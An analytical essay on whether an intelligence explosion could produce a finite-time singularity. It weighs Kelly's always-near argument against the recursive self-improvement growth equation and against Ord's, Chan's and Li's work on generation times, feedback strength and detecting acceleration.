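Kurzweil had adopted a weak version of the event horizon view before Yudkowsky wrote his post. Yudkowsky files him under accelerating change, but when Kelly attacked his curves in 2006, Kurzweil replied by comparing the singularity to a black hole. He called seeing past a black hole's horizon "difficult rather than impossible", because the radiation that black holes emit may carry information out and because people can use their intelligence to infer what is inside. He thought people could similarly make meaningful statements about the world after the singularity. Later in the reply, he also described the feedback loop of the intelligence explosion, predicting that the process that creates intelligence will "go into hyper drive" once people have reverse-engineered the brain.

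Kurzweil's reply is consistent, although it uses all three schools in a few paragraphs and so resembles the "Singularity paste" that Yudkowsky complained people make by mashing them together. It combines the strong claim of accelerating change with milder versions of the other two, which leave room for forecasts. However, the event-horizon defence doesn't answer Kelly's objection that the curve doesn't single out a date, because the difficulty of seeing past a certain point doesn't single one out either.

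Kelly's essay mixes the three ideas in the same way. In his summary of Vinge, computers design better computers, a graph of their progress climbs towards infinity, and a veil then hides the future. Since the summary combines all three, it is understandable that he thought his argument about the graph refuted them all.

Kelly seems to have changed his mind about this in 2026. Under the reissued essay, a reader objected that the argument works for smooth exponentials but not for phase transitions, where the rules change abruptly although the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when steadily heated water starts to boil. The reply is evidently Kelly's, since the writer answers as the essay's author. He agreed that the old-fashioned singularity was about a phase transition, like the horizon of a black hole, and not about exponentials. He said people had since conflated it with an intelligence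 explosion, which was supposed to bring it about. He would "plead guilty" to doing the same, and thought it better to separate the two.

Nineteen years after Yudkowsky's post, Kelly drew much the same distinctions. He also conceded that a phase transition could come any day, so he no longer thinks his always-near argument rules out a sudden change in kind. He did not retract anything he had said about whether human minds can build smarter ones.

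## Whether recursive self-improvement escapes the argument

Kelly's argument about curves depends on a constant doubling time, but the intelligence explosion school has a reason to expect a shrinking one. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which helps to build the next. If better systems do this work faster, the time between improvements shrinks. This feedback loop gives a reason for the pattern to continue, which a curve drawn through past data does not, and people can check whether that reason holds.

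The usual equation for the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the capability of AI systems, k is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. With r = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. With r = 2, it improves four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Any r above 1 shortens successive doublings by a constant factor, 2^(1 − r), so an endless series of them fits into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

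Such a curve looks different to observers at different dates. On a chart of exponential growth with two-year doublings, the curve ten years before the right-hand edge is always at 1/32 of its full height. With r = 2, the fraction is y/(y + 10), where y is the number of years left before the fixed date. That is 91 per cent with a century left, 50 per cent with ten years and 9 per cent with one.

Kelly anticipated recursive self-improvement. On The Technium, he counts evolution as a kind of learning and says that intelligence has therefore been bootstrapping itself all along. But such loops differ in how much of the work they speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. People still did much of the designing, and they didn't work twice as fast with each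 generation of chips. If AI systems take over more of the research, each advance will speed up a larger share of it.

### Solomonoff's example and generation time

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI systems do all the work of keeping Moore's law going. Each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of these systems, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the following ones take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, for a total of four years.

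In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses this example to show what a finite-time singularity requires. He first points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If dA/dt equals A log A, for instance, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. An observer on that curve could tell early from late by the growth rate, but would find no date at which A becomes infinite.

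Ord's main result concerns generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, whereas real systems improve in steps. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date, however large the gains are. A finite-time singularity therefore requires the generation time to fall quickly towards zero. If generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ year and so on, the time falls too slowly, because the sum grows without limit. Halving the time at each step is fast enough, and then even a fixed gain per generation produces a singularity.

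Solomonoff's example passes this test only because the doublings can become arbitrarily short. It would fail if every doubling took at least a quarter of a year.

| Doublings completed | Year, without a floor | Year, with a floor of ¼ year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.938 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 5.25 |

The two versions diverge after 3.75 years. With the floor, nothing special happens in year 4, and capability grows sixteenfold a year from then on. This growth is exponential, so the always-near argument applies again. A chart of the previous two years looks the same in year 6 as in year 16, and anyone who read its steep end as a sign of an approaching singularity would be wrong both times.

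The argument doesn't apply to the years before that. The pace rises from half a doubling a year at the start to four doublings a year by year 3.75. Unlike an exponential, this curve has a "knee", which shows up as a bend even on a logarithmic scale, so someone who lived through it would have seen something happen at a particular time.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds a model, but he expects these to stop producing gains while the model stays the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. He sketches an explosion in which growth speeds up from an exponential at human speed to one at machine speed, then levels off near some ceiling.

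A floor does not guarantee exponential growth, however. Growth is exponential in the example because each generation doubles capability. If the gains per generation also grow, the doubling time can keep shrinking. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the loop in which improvements take three months to reach the AI workforce. The delay removes the singularity, but in the paper's calculation the *logarithm* of capability eventually doubles about every six months, which is much faster than exponential growth.

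Exponential growth does not make the process safe either. Ord describes AI that speeds up research tenfold and then provides no further speed-up. The curve would still be exponential, and Kelly's point about it would still hold, but people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Kelly's objections to the loop

Kelly also questions whether recursive self-improvement can start. He distinguishes minds by what they can build. A Type 1 mind can imagine another intelligence but can't make a copy of itself. A Type 2 mind can make artificial minds as good as itself, but not substantially smarter ones. A Type 3 mind can make a smarter mind, which can in turn make one smarter still. He says people assume they have Type 3 minds, but a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant and still can't build a mind smarter than its own. Greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly.

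Kurzweil replied that chimps lack the prerequisites for technology of any kind. He attributed the difference to a few small genetic changes that gave humans a larger skull and cortex and a thumb that can manipulate things well. He added that people have already modelled and simulated some of the processes in their own brains. His reply explains why the chimp is a poor comparison, but it doesn't show that humans are Type 3. Simulating parts of a brain is at most a step towards copying one, and copying one would make us Type 2.

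Kelly had given up part of the objection by September 2008, when he posted his critique *Thinkism* on The Technium. In it he sees nothing in our minds that would prevent us from making a machine as smart as we are, and he thinks a smarter one is probable. The remaining doubt is whether that smarter machine could build a better one.

Later events have weakened this doubt but not removed it. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. So people have built AI systems that help build their successors, but they haven't shown that these systems could do it alone or that the chain would continue far beyond human ability. Kelly's types also don't specify how much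 each mind improves on the last. A long line of Type 3 minds would not produce an explosion if each were only slightly better than the last and no faster at research.

"Thinkism" grants the smarter machine and attacks the speed. Kelly imagines people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much", because the AI would still have to wait for its experiments. He contrasts this with a scenario in which the AI solves protein folding in hours, orders proteins by email and has the parts for advanced nanotechnology in two days. (Even that AI has to wait for FedEx.)

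Michael Anissimov's *Think Twice* argues that thinking is often the bottleneck. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded balloon flight was in 1783. In the Second World War, by Anissimov's count, six years produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. He guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war, although chemical and biological processes ran no faster. The guess is rough, and some of that work had begun before the war. But if it is even close to right, peacetime research was much slower than it could have been.

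In Ord's terms, Kelly claims that generation time has a floor. Anissimov's suggestions would lower the floor without removing it. If ten well-chosen experiments could do the work of a thousand, and each had to wait for the previous result, research would go a hundred times faster but would still take time. So Kelly is probably right that progress can't become instant, but it doesn't follow that "you can relax". The quarter-year floor in the table also rules out instant progress, and it still allows a sixteenfold gain every year.

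Kelly's examples also come mostly from outside the loop of AI improving AI. Slow cells would delay a cure for ageing, and physicists would still need a collider, but AI research needs neither. Its slowest experiments are probably training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more, about the same as the floor in the table. Developers could avoid these long runs by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training, though nobody yet knows how much either would help.

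### How strong the feedback is

Even without a floor, an explosion may not happen if r is too small. Ed Felten, the sceptical computer scientist on the Princeton CITP blog, uses chess as an example. Computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially for more than thirty years, while the best programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing skill, rose in roughly a straight line. If designing machines is like this, the rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible, though he says nobody can know for sure.

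The example depends heavily on the choice of scale. Ord notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale, since equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. The straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. If a rating grows like T log T, as in Felten's formula, the odds of winning grow roughly like T^T, which eventually overtakes any exponential. But neither the rating nor the odds reach infinity at a finite date, so Felten's assumption would rule out a finite-time singularity on both scales. Whether it rules out an "explosion" depends on which scale matters for the machines' work.

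Felten also wrote in his first post that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Princeton CITP that nearly every measure of human output had done so over the long run, with population growth rising from about 0.001 to 1 per cent a year. The population curves show that Christiano was right about the history, but past human growth doesn't establish the value of r for software.

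Chan and colleagues have tried to estimate r in the feedback equation. They assume that AI systems do all the research, so that better software means proportionally more research labour, and they ignore limits on computing power and data. The outcome then depends on two numbers. The returns to scale on research labour are 1.40, so doubling the labour makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality roughly halves the growth rate that the same labour can sustain. The gain from extra labour outweighs this loss, and the growth rate rises by 31 per cent with each doubling of software quality. This makes r equal to 1 + 1.40 − 1.01, or 1.39.

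Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. They estimate that software progress now doubles the efficiency of training in 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

The two numbers are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates, which they based on the history of three subfields of AI research. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each subfield. Their estimates are very uncertain. An explosion requires the ratio of the two numbers to be above 1, and the 90 per cent ranges for that ratio are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third range excludes a fizzle.

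The 1.40 is also surprisingly high. The standard economic model, as Ord describes it, caps this number at 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts. The estimate may be higher because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and some of the resulting progress was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but also list reasons why the true ratio could be higher, such as improvements made after a model's main training, which most estimates leave out. Lowering the 1.40 to 1 and leaving the other number alone would make r 0.99 and growth almost exactly exponential, although a new estimate would probably change both numbers.

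### What an observer could tell

By one widely used measure, AI progress has sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with 50% success. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three months. They tentatively extrapolate that, if the faster trend continued, AI systems could by mid-2028 do tasks that take a human expert several months.

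A true exponential has a constant doubling time, so a doubling time that has more than halved is a real change in the growth rather than Kelly's mirage. The change may not be the start of an explosion, and the trend alone doesn't show how much of the change came from AI doing AI research.

Ord warns against reading too much into time horizons. They resemble the average time a machine runs before failing. That average goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100 per cent, which is an unremarkable event. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, but might still be bad at learning from experience or at original work. Time horizons also measure duration rather than speed, so a longer one doesn't imply a shorter generation time.

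His other warning applies to any measure. Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how the loop behaves at every level of capability still to come. Accelerating data is evidence for an explosion, but it can't confirm one. If monthly growth started at 10 per cent and rose by ten points every month, the total would grow faster than exponentially and still never reach infinity.

Li and colleagues ask the narrower question of how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random intervals and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average interval stays the same under steady growth, but shrinks a little after every improvement under acceleration. The observer knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, and must keep the chance of mistaking either pattern for the other to 5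 per cent. Using Chan and colleagues' central estimates, Li and colleagues obtain these figures.

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements needed | Average time to see them | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | about 9 days |

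Small improvements barely change the pace, so an observer needs to see many of them to detect the acceleration, but they arrive quickly and leave time to respond. When improvements are large, the acceleration is obvious after a handful, but by then it is nearly over. A real observer would do worse, because nobody knows the exact starting rate or agrees on what counts as one improvement.

A forecast's relative uncertainty also stays the same as the date approaches. After each improvement in this model, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, so the expected time left and the spread around it shrink by the same factor. For improvements that double capability, the standard deviation is always about 37 per cent of the expected time left, which is 3.7 months with ten months to go and 11 days with one month to go. The relative uncertainty therefore has the sameness Kelly describes,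 even though the date is getting closer.

Li and colleagues present all these numbers as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts. The results are very sensitive to r. With the same starting pace and very small improvements, an r of 1.39 puts the singularity about 17 months away, while an r of 1.01 puts it 54 years away. In the second case each doubling takes 99.3 per cent as long as the one before, so for decades the curve would be almost impossible to tell from an exponential.
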